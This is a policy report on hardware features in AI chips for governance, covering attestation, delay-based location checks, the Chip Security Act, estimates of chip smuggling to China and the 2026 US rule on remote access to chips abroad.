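# Matching AI chip hardware mechanisms to governance objectives

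## What AI chips can report or refuse, and three questions that decide which feature fits

Hardware mechanisms for AI governance are features in or attached to an AI chip that report on the chip or restrict it to support a rule, such as an export ban, a domestic law on training large AI models, or an agreement between rival states. They appeal to policymakers because the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of computing hardware, which is physical and, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied over the internet. However, most of these features exist only as designs or as parts that chipmakers built for other purposes. A feature that serves one rule well can also be nearly useless for another.

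Every such arrangement has an operator, who holds and runs the chips and so could break the rule, and a verifier, who judges from the evidence it receives whether the operator followed the rule.

### The chips and who makes them

A data-centre AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at the same time, and these make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. It draws hundreds of watts and works alongside thousands of others in a purpose-built facility. Engineers count its work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, and lawmakers have adopted this measure. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, which the White House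 revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents before adding them up. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and a chip twice as fast counts as two.

Nobody trains a leading model on a handful of chips because it would take too long. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it sustains 40% of that, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip about 7,900 years, 10,000 chips about nine and a half months, and 100,000 chips about 29 days. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses.

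The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Each one works on a share of the data or of the model, and the results have to be combined before the next step can begin, so a training cluster needs very fast links as well as fast chips. The need for fast links may be weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier models, the most capable of the day.

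Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia dominates the design, the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the manufacturing, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, which keeps newcomers out. A government that persuades or compels a few companies can therefore get a feature into nearly every new advanced chip. This leverage is temporary, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip projects, China is investing heavily in domestic production, and every chip that ships without the feature adds to a stock that is harder to govern. Ansari estimates that the leverage will end somewhere between 2032 and 2036, and that the harder features will take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest there is little time to spare.

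### How a chip signs a report

Four security terms come up in almost every proposal. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip from the moment it powers up. A root of trust is the part of the chip that everything else relies on without checking. On the H100, it depends on secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the silicon at manufacture. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets the chip run its firmware only if the firmware carries a valid digital signature from the maker. Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key held in the chip.

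Suppose a regulator wants to check whether a particular chip still runs approved firmware. When the chip is new, it generates two linked keys, a private one that never leaves it and a public one that the regulator files in a register. Months later, the regulator sends the chip a random number that has never been used before. The chip replies with a message containing its serial number, a digital fingerprint of its firmware, a count of the operations since its last report, and the same random number, all signed with the private key. The regulator checks the signature against the public key on file. A valid signature shows that the message came from this chip and wasn't altered on the way, and the random number shows that the chip wrote the message after receiving the request.

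A chip's signature can be valid even when the data it signs is false. The H100 already counts its own operations for debugging, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset such counters. The scheme also fails if the operator can extract the chip's private key, because another chip elsewhere could then use the key to impersonate it.

Some proposals rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a larger protected area of a processor that runs code out of reach of the machine's owner. Cloud companies use TEEs to reassure customers that nobody is looking at their data. The H100's TEE is the obvious starting point for governance, but Nvidia designed it for customers sharing a cloud, and it does not protect the chip from someone with the tools to physically tamper with it.

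### What chips can be made to do

Ansari's taxonomy rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, some in the chip and some around it. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear route to a product. The table applies these ratings to the six functions most often proposed for the chip itself.

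| Feature | What the chip does | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Signs a message with a key that no other chip holds | Near-term on commercial security features; requires R&D to resist a state |
| Bounding location | Answers a timed signal from a server at a known place, so that the delay limits how far away it can be | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
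| Counting work | Keeps a tally of operations that the operator cannot reset | Requires R&D |
| Describing a workload | Signs a claim about the job, such as which dataset the training used, without revealing the model | Requires R&D |
| Limiting links | Exchanges data at high speed only with an authorised group of chips | Speculative |
| Requiring an operating licence | Stops or slows when a signed, expiring permission runs out | Requires R&D; remote shut-off is speculative politically |

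None of the six reaches the top tier. Ansari rates only measures outside the chip as deployable today: cloud providers' billing records, electricity monitoring, customs data, physical inspections, export controls and reporting duties.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more optimistic, but the apparent disagreement is mostly about which attackers the chips must withstand. The report found that chipmakers had already widely deployed much of the required functionality. Most of it has commercial precedent. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors. But CNAS also said that these components need hardening before anyone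 relies on them against a determined owner with the chip in hand, and estimated that this would take 18 months at best and up to four years.

Ansari's ratings also deserve some caution because they are one author's reading of the published literature. Ansari took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed, and chipmakers may have unpublished work that is further along. As a rough ordering, the ratings seem sound: getting a chip to report its identity is easier than getting it to report what it has been doing, and stopping it reliably is harder than either of the easy location checks.

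### Three objectives

Keeping exported chips away from forbidden users is the most documented objective. The concern is diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user that the export licence forbids. The exporting government mainly needs to know where the chip is and who has it, and often doesn't need to know what it computes. Who counts as forbidden also changes. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalised a decision to permit sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes the desired end state of the controls as still unresolved. A feature that hard-wires this year's list of banned countries would therefore become outdated.

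A domestic regulator overseeing frontier training usually knows who the large developers are and where their data centres are. It lacks independent evidence of how much computation went into a model and whether the developer disclosed every training run. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on developers' own figures. Because a domestic regulator also has courts, auditors and fines, it can use a chip's report to supplement other evidence and need not rely on the report alone.

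Checking that a rival state keeps an agreed limit is the most demanding of the three. The verifier has no legal power over the operator, the operator may have the resources of a national laboratory, and neither side will open its models to the other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a separate processor that produces checkable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. They expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance.

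Much of the feature list nonetheless comes from the export-control debate. When BIS (2023) tightened the chip rules that October, it also asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large dual-use models, and suggested that chips with such limits might be exempted from the controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) quotes the request as a signal to industry. Two January 2024 reports shaped the later discussion, one by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation and the other by CNAS on governable chips, and both began from US export controls. The RAND report's subtitle repeats the title of the BIS request, while the CNAS report opens with the weaknesses of the controls and places international agreements among the later applications. Because of this history, it is worth checking for each later use whether a feature designed to hinder smugglers is also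 useful against a licensed developer or a treaty partner.

### Who is the adversary?

Ansari sorts adversaries by what they can do. A commercial firm that wants to avoid a fee or a reporting duty will mostly attack through software, by altering firmware or disguising its workload. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can, in principle, counter much of this. A well-resourced non-state group in a permissive country can also attack the hardware, using equipment that anyone can buy to infer a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power draw, or to disrupt the supply voltage at the right instant so that a licence check fails open.

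A state can do all that and also cut into the chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that these physical attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, and that the more serious danger from a state is a backdoor planted in the design or at the factory, which would spread through a whole production run. The argument about scale holds for features that an attacker must defeat chip by chip. It is much weaker for limits on links between chips because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, a few compromised devices could connect supposedly separate clusters and carry just enough data to train one model across all of them.

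An adversary's fear of detection matters as well as its skill. CNAS classifies adversaries by how much they spend and how much they mind being detected. Minimally adversarial actors spend little and are very averse to detection, covertly adversarial actors spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and openly adversarial actors do not mind being detected. A treaty partner may be far more capable than a smuggler and still be easier to deter, because it could lose the agreement if caught.

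### How sure must the verifier be?

This depends on the assurance level, meaning how likely the verifier is to catch a given adversary committing a violation of a given size, and how soon. Suppose an operator has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips, and inspectors always recognise a tampered chip when they open one. Opening 50 chips at random gives them about a 39% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, and opening 300 gives about 95%. Whether 39% is good enough depends on what 100 chips could do and on what happens to an operator who is caught.

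Two standards of protection follow from this. No relevant attacker has the means to interfere with a tamper-proof chip. A tamper-evident chip can still fall to an attack, but the attack leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right target against states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating but cannot physically prevent it. CNAS treats tamper evidence as a feasible intermediate step that is sufficient where occasional inspections are possible.

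A broken seal is useful only if someone inspects it and the operator fears the result. Both conditions may hold in a declared data centre, one whose existence and chips the operator has disclosed to the verifier. Neither holds in a warehouse full of smuggled chips, so the chip has to resist tampering by itself or disable itself in response, for instance by erasing the key it needs to start.

Self-destruction has its own problem because sensors sometimes raise false alarms. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 raised one every three years, the operator would face about 90 a day.

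### Who is the verifier?

The same signed report can convince one verifier but not another, depending on whether they trust the chip's manufacturer. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) assume that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody with physical access to the hardware will attack it. A US regulator may trust Nvidia, but the Chinese government has little reason to accept a report whose credibility depends on an American company. The US government would have the same problem with a report from a Chinese chip.

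Operators also have reasons for distrust. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with built-in access for government eavesdropping, and public opposition contributed to its failure. A feature that reports to a verifier adds a new channel through which data could leave the data centre, and a developer or a military will want to know exactly what it sends.

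Several researchers recommend publishing the design of the security component. This would let both sides read what the component is supposed to do, but it would not show that the finished chip matches the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined the available checks from design through fabrication and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Rival states would therefore need to combine several techniques before either could rely on a chip that the other helped make.

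## Checking that exported chips have not been smuggled: the Chip Security Act

Smuggling an AI chip into China usually starts with a legal sale in another country. For example, a company in Malaysia buys servers, gives a plausible account of who will use them, and later ships them to China. The exporter may never find out, because many chips change hands several times. Nvidia sells some of its chips directly, but others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors and many small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). US law holds Nvidia and the server builders responsible for a later resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, although they have to follow up on warning signs.

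The Chip Security Act, a US bill that was close to passing in December 2026, would require some way of checking on chips after they are sold. The checks would concern a chip's location, so they would not detect a Chinese firm remotely renting chips in a Malaysian data centre.

### How many chips get through

The newest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm whose model follows AI chips from production to destination. In late 2026 it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis did not give a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, divided the total by one chip's rated power and got 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or about 2.1 million if all were H200s. Both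 numbers are too high if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s.

*Chip Smuggling* (2026), a blog post, reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, potentially a third of the country's computing capacity. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad to estimate a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk was confident only in the order of magnitude, partly because smuggling is so opaque. A third of that total would be about 930,000, which is at least within Epoch's range.

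Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites an older, much-quoted CNAS figure of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. It also gives 276,000 for 2026, but that number rests on an assumption by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that smugglers obtain 4% of planned US production. These are annual figures and the others are running totals, so they conflict less than they seem to.

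This evidence is too imprecise to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year, but it does show that the problem is large. Even Epoch's low figure is nearly three times the roughly 100,000 chips that a leading developer uses, although the smuggled chips are presumably spread over many buyers.

Southeast Asia worries US officials most. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Heavy imports don't prove smuggling, since Singapore and Malaysia host many legitimate data centres. But Tom's Hardware reports in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* that the US nonprofit C4ADS traced chips reaching China through purchases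 by research institutions, transshipment via countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and, above all, shell companies.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a sales executive in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that $510 million worth of equipment then went on to China, and that Alibaba obtained it there.

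The alleged deception of inspectors matters most here. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the conspirators set out non-working replicas of the servers, repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already left. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers would have missed the substitution.

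A replica has no working chip, however, so it can't sign anything. If the inspector had switched on each machine and had its chip sign a random challenge with its secret key, the replicas would have failed at once. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this as the stronger test, with serial numbers as a quick first screen. The test also works remotely, with the added advantage that the verifier can time the answer.

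### Timing the reply

Delay-based location checking adds a timer to the signed report described in the first section. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, starts the timer when it sends the random number and stops it when the chip's signed reply arrives. If the signature is valid, the server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance to the chip.

The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server because no signal travels faster than light. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the highest speed the signal could have had, the distance *d* satisfies *d* ≤ *vt*/2. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a signal that returns after 10 milliseconds has travelled at most about 3,000 km, and the chip is within about 1,500 km. If the signal travels through optical fibre, where light moves at roughly two-thirds of that speed, the bound falls to about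 1,000 km.

The 1,500 km figure is the safe one to use because the tighter figure assumes that the signal travelled only through optical fiber. A smuggler could instead use a radio link, which carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. The closest part of China, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,800 km away, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, whatever route the signal took. The 10 milliseconds also include the time the chip needs to compute its signature, so the chip must be even closer than the total reply time implies.

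A smuggler might move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and leave an ordinary computer in Johor to relay messages. That computer receives the challenge almost immediately but can't answer it, because the key is inside the chip. It can't prepare an answer in advance either, because each challenge uses a new random number. It has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply. The round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds at light speed and 26 in fibre, so the landmark can't get a valid answer within 10 milliseconds.

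Congestion and roundabout routes also only add delay, so they can make an honest chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. The verifier can therefore repeat the measurement many times and keep the shortest result. It can also measure from several landmarks, since the chip must lie where all the resulting circles overlap.

The time margin is much tighter near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China, and producing the signature alone might take that long. Supporters of the bill tend not to mention this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, says the method finds a chip to within about 50 miles. A guaranteed bound of 50 miles (80 km) would require a round trip of about half a millisecond, which is possible only with a landmark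 very close to the chip and a very fast signature.

Software can estimate a chip's location more precisely than the hard bound does, but without the bound's guarantee. O'Gara and colleagues describe converting delays into estimated distances and combining the estimates from several landmarks. These estimates depend on how fast traffic normally moves, which a smuggler can change. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a private fibre line can make a distant chip look near, and that deliberate delays can make its position less certain. If a verifier has learned that 20 milliseconds usually means 1,000 km of indirect internet routes, a straight private line could put the chip 2,000 km away without raising suspicion. For a yes-or-no question such as "could this chip be in China?", the hard bound is preferable wherever the geography allows it.

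Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia H100s, but give no accuracy figure. Their high rating for the method's effectiveness is a judgement about the design, not a measured result.

Cost is less of a worry. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, put firmware development below $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari reads the same study as putting setup and maintenance below $1 million over several years, with a few dozen landmarks. By the Action Fund's figures, the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

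### Copied keys, silent chips and chips in boxes

A valid, quick reply shows that a device holding the chip's key is nearby. If a smuggler has copied the key, a cheap computer in Johor can send that reply while the chip is anywhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel (2026), names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract a key.

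Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical irregularities. Their program makes the many small processors inside a chip race to increment a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which processors get there first, and the order of arrival is the chip's fingerprint. A random seed from the verifier changes the race every time, so replaying an old recording does not work. They ran the program on 24 Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each, and matched a fresh fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two fresh runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

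These percentages measure success at telling chips apart, not at locating them. They come from only 24 chips, whereas a real register would hold hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel say they still need to establish whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or travel.

Timing may be the harder problem, because each fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 4,350 km at light speed. Using the key for the timed challenge and the fingerprint to identify the chip doesn't help, because a relay with the copied key could answer the challenge locally and forward the fingerprint request to the real chip. Fingerprints could make a copied key less useful, but the current version can't replace the key in a location check.

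Copying keys is laborious if each chip needs its own laboratory session. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would be far worse, because anyone who found it could copy the keys of thousands of chips.

A smuggler who can't copy the key can simply leave the checks unanswered. A missing answer proves very little about any one chip, because the chip may be switched off, broken, or in a secure facility with no outside connection. Failures are fairly rare, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 in a normal year, and could report a similar number of diverted chips as broken unless it had to hand over the failed ones.

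Chips in crates and warehouses also can't respond to a location check, so the verifier can't locate them between export and installation, when diversion may be easiest. A deadline for first contact would help. A chip that left the US in January and hadn't responded by April, for instance, would be listed as possibly smuggled. The check would also miss chips already in China, because nobody there has a reason to install the firmware that would report them.

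### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the official action line, which The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reproduces, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. *UNANIMOUS*, from Huizenga's office, gives the same count. Committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded one later, which may explain the difference.

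The committee's version covers more than pings. It calls for a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, and it leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options. The fullest wording is in a revised text from June 2026, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill:

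- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that all the chips are accounted for, provided it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal;
- pings through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries.

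The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but a person signs them and the chip is not involved. The June text also accepts them from other entities that Commerce considers reliable.

The Chip Security Act, the bill best known for chip tracking, doesn't oblige Commerce to require any feature in a chip. The June text adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This keeps costs down and lets the measure start quickly, but chipmakers would have to add the better key protection needed against a capable smuggler voluntarily or under some other rule.

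The deadlines have slipped since 2025. All of those below run from enactment unless the table says otherwise.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | Committee text, March 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism required on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | 1 year; must include the duty | 1 year; may include the duty |
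| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may, up to 2 years after the assessment | Same as March |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that improved mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the bill passes. That is the worst case, since the bill's dates are deadlines and the Commerce Department can act sooner.

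The reporting duty may be the most important line in the table. Under the March text, somebody must tell BIS about any signs of tampering, and about any case where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This deals with much of the problem of chips that stop responding, because the failure to respond must itself be reported. The Action Fund's page, written about an earlier version, describes a narrower duty in which companies report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so a company that never looked for evidence would rarely have anything to report. The June change from a rule that "includes" the duty to one that "may include" it therefore weakens the bill considerably, and Commerce would have to restore the duty when it writes the rule.

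The June text also lets mechanisms vary by region and buyer, so Commerce could require more of a new reseller in Malaysia than of a US cloud company in Germany. It allows Commerce to waive the requirements under certain conditions, including when they would unduly burden US competitiveness.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in late 2026. Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg on 4 December, wrote that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had approved adding it to the defence bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks said the Chip Security Act had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, so the reporting duty could still take either form.

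### Feasibility, privacy and surprise

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may disagree. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

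Foster's account fits what Nvidia has done in public, though he wants the bill to pass, nobody put the remark in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and days before Scott's approval Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to run its own tracking software. It is therefore hard to defend calling location verification infeasible, though it is fair to call it untested, at least at the scale of a worldwide deployment. Neither objection is a reason to reject the whole bill, because Commerce could begin with audits and company statements while it tries out pings.

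Nvidia has also objected to back doors, kill switches and spyware. The Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. That somewhat overstates the relevant clause, which says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On a plain reading, this stops anyone from using the Act to justify a kill switch. It does not obviously ban one under some other law, and the June text separately preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. A ping by itself can't stop a chip or reveal what it is computing, so it has little in common with the eavesdropping access in the Clipper chip.

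On privacy, the Action Fund argues that chip owners already collect far more sensitive data, such as each chip's power use, and that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem. The first point is convincing, but the second needs qualifying because the June text lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip and demand the information needed for it. Rehman would make this record compulsory. Without some such register, BIS would struggle to know which chips should be sending location data, so this loss of privacy is probably unavoidable if the checks are to work. The loss can be kept small, since knowing that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore reveals very little about its owner, and secure sites with no network connection could use audits instead.

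Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't mention surprise ones. An operator who knows the audit date can bring chips back for the day or, as in the Super Micro case, set out replicas. Rehman is right about the risk, but the bill's wording allows unannounced audits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations.

Surprise checks can also be done more cheaply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip from Shenzhen through customs and to Kuala Lumpur in that time. The receiving staff would still need to test the chip, since a smuggler could put the requested serial number on a different one.

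### Enough evidence to send an inspector

BIS can't inspect every overseas data centre. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and they don't expect even the $450 million requested for 2027 to close the gap. A location check is therefore useful in practice if it helps BIS send its available inspectors to better places. This requires a much lower assurance level than proving where each chip is.

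A hypothetical example shows how an imperfect check can still help inspectors. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips that should answer pings, and smugglers have taken 2% of them to China. In a given month, faults and repairs leave 1% of the remaining chips unconfirmed. Smugglers have copied the keys of a fifth of the smuggled chips, so those chips pass the check. The check flags 16,000 smuggled chips and 9,800 others, and misses 4,000 smuggled chips. An inspector who picks a chip at random from the flagged list has a 62% chance of finding a smuggled one, compared with 2% when picking from all the chips.

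Real smuggling should stand out more than that, because hardware failures are scattered and smugglers move chips in bulk. In the Super Micro case, the diverted equipment was worth $510 million, about a fifth of what the buyer had purchased. At the $36,000 to $50,000 per chip that the Action Fund's figures imply, that is roughly 10,000 to 14,000 chips. Hardware failures normally account for about half a percent of chips a year, so if a fifth of a customer's chips stop responding, or never start, an inspection is justified even if nobody knows exactly where the chips are.

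Smugglers would adapt, most likely by spreading purchases over many small buyers or by diverting chips slowly enough that the losses pass for breakdowns. Both methods make smuggling slower and more expensive, but some chips would still get through. Export controls can tolerate that better than most rules can, since a few hundred chips are of little use for training a leading model. But they can't tolerate a flaw that lets smugglers copy keys by the thousand, because the smuggled chips would still appear to be in Malaysia and inspectors following the list would go to the wrong sites. BIS would therefore still need to visit some sites at random, including those whose chips all respond on time.

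## Controlling who rents chips abroad: the US rule of November 2026

Remote access means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. For example, a company in Beijing could rent an Nvidia chip in a Johor data centre and train a model on it over the internet. The chip would pass every location check because it is where its export papers say it should be, but the company would still get the computing power that US export controls are supposed to deny it.

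BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, a supplier has needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer operates, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore couldn't buy an H100 without a licence, but it could apparently rent 10,000 of them without one.

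ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of the computing power it could use to train its most advanced models. It puts that third at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and calls its numbers illustrative. The shares are very rough, because these numbers imply a national total of at least 6 million, more than twice the 2.8 million cited earlier.

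### What the rule requires

BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect when published on 19 November (BIS, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, 2026). An interim final rule binds companies at once, while the agency is still collecting comments.

The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. Covered companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia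 and Iran.

The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a cluster over several buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites, including digitally linked ones, that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppliers also can't avoid it by not asking questions. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS also expects a supplier to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), if the data centre can't or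 won't provide these details, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

The table below draws on that article and on two law firms' accounts, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

| Situation | Does someone need a licence? |
|---|---|
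| New chips for a foreign data centre that gives covered companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes, in any country, even if a US company runs the site |
| A foreign data centre that was already doing this | Yes, within 90 days, so by about 17 February 2027 |
| Installed chips that an operator later switches to this use | Yes, and the operator may have to apply |
| Any advanced AI chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier reports monthly |
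| Any advanced AI chips for the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the deal involves only preapproved entities |
| A Chinese company renting chips inside the United States | No |

The last row shows an odd gap, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Johor could try to rent them in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

Section 744.24 has one exclusion, for computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. This could matter a great deal in Johor, because DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform that, according to ChinaTalk, is probably ByteDance. Chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and checking which they are doing would require a way to classify workloads.

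The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The firm doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The legal basis looks weakest for the duty on existing data centres, because WilmerHale could not find which prohibition their licences would lift. Licensing shipments of new chips is much closer to what BIS has always done.

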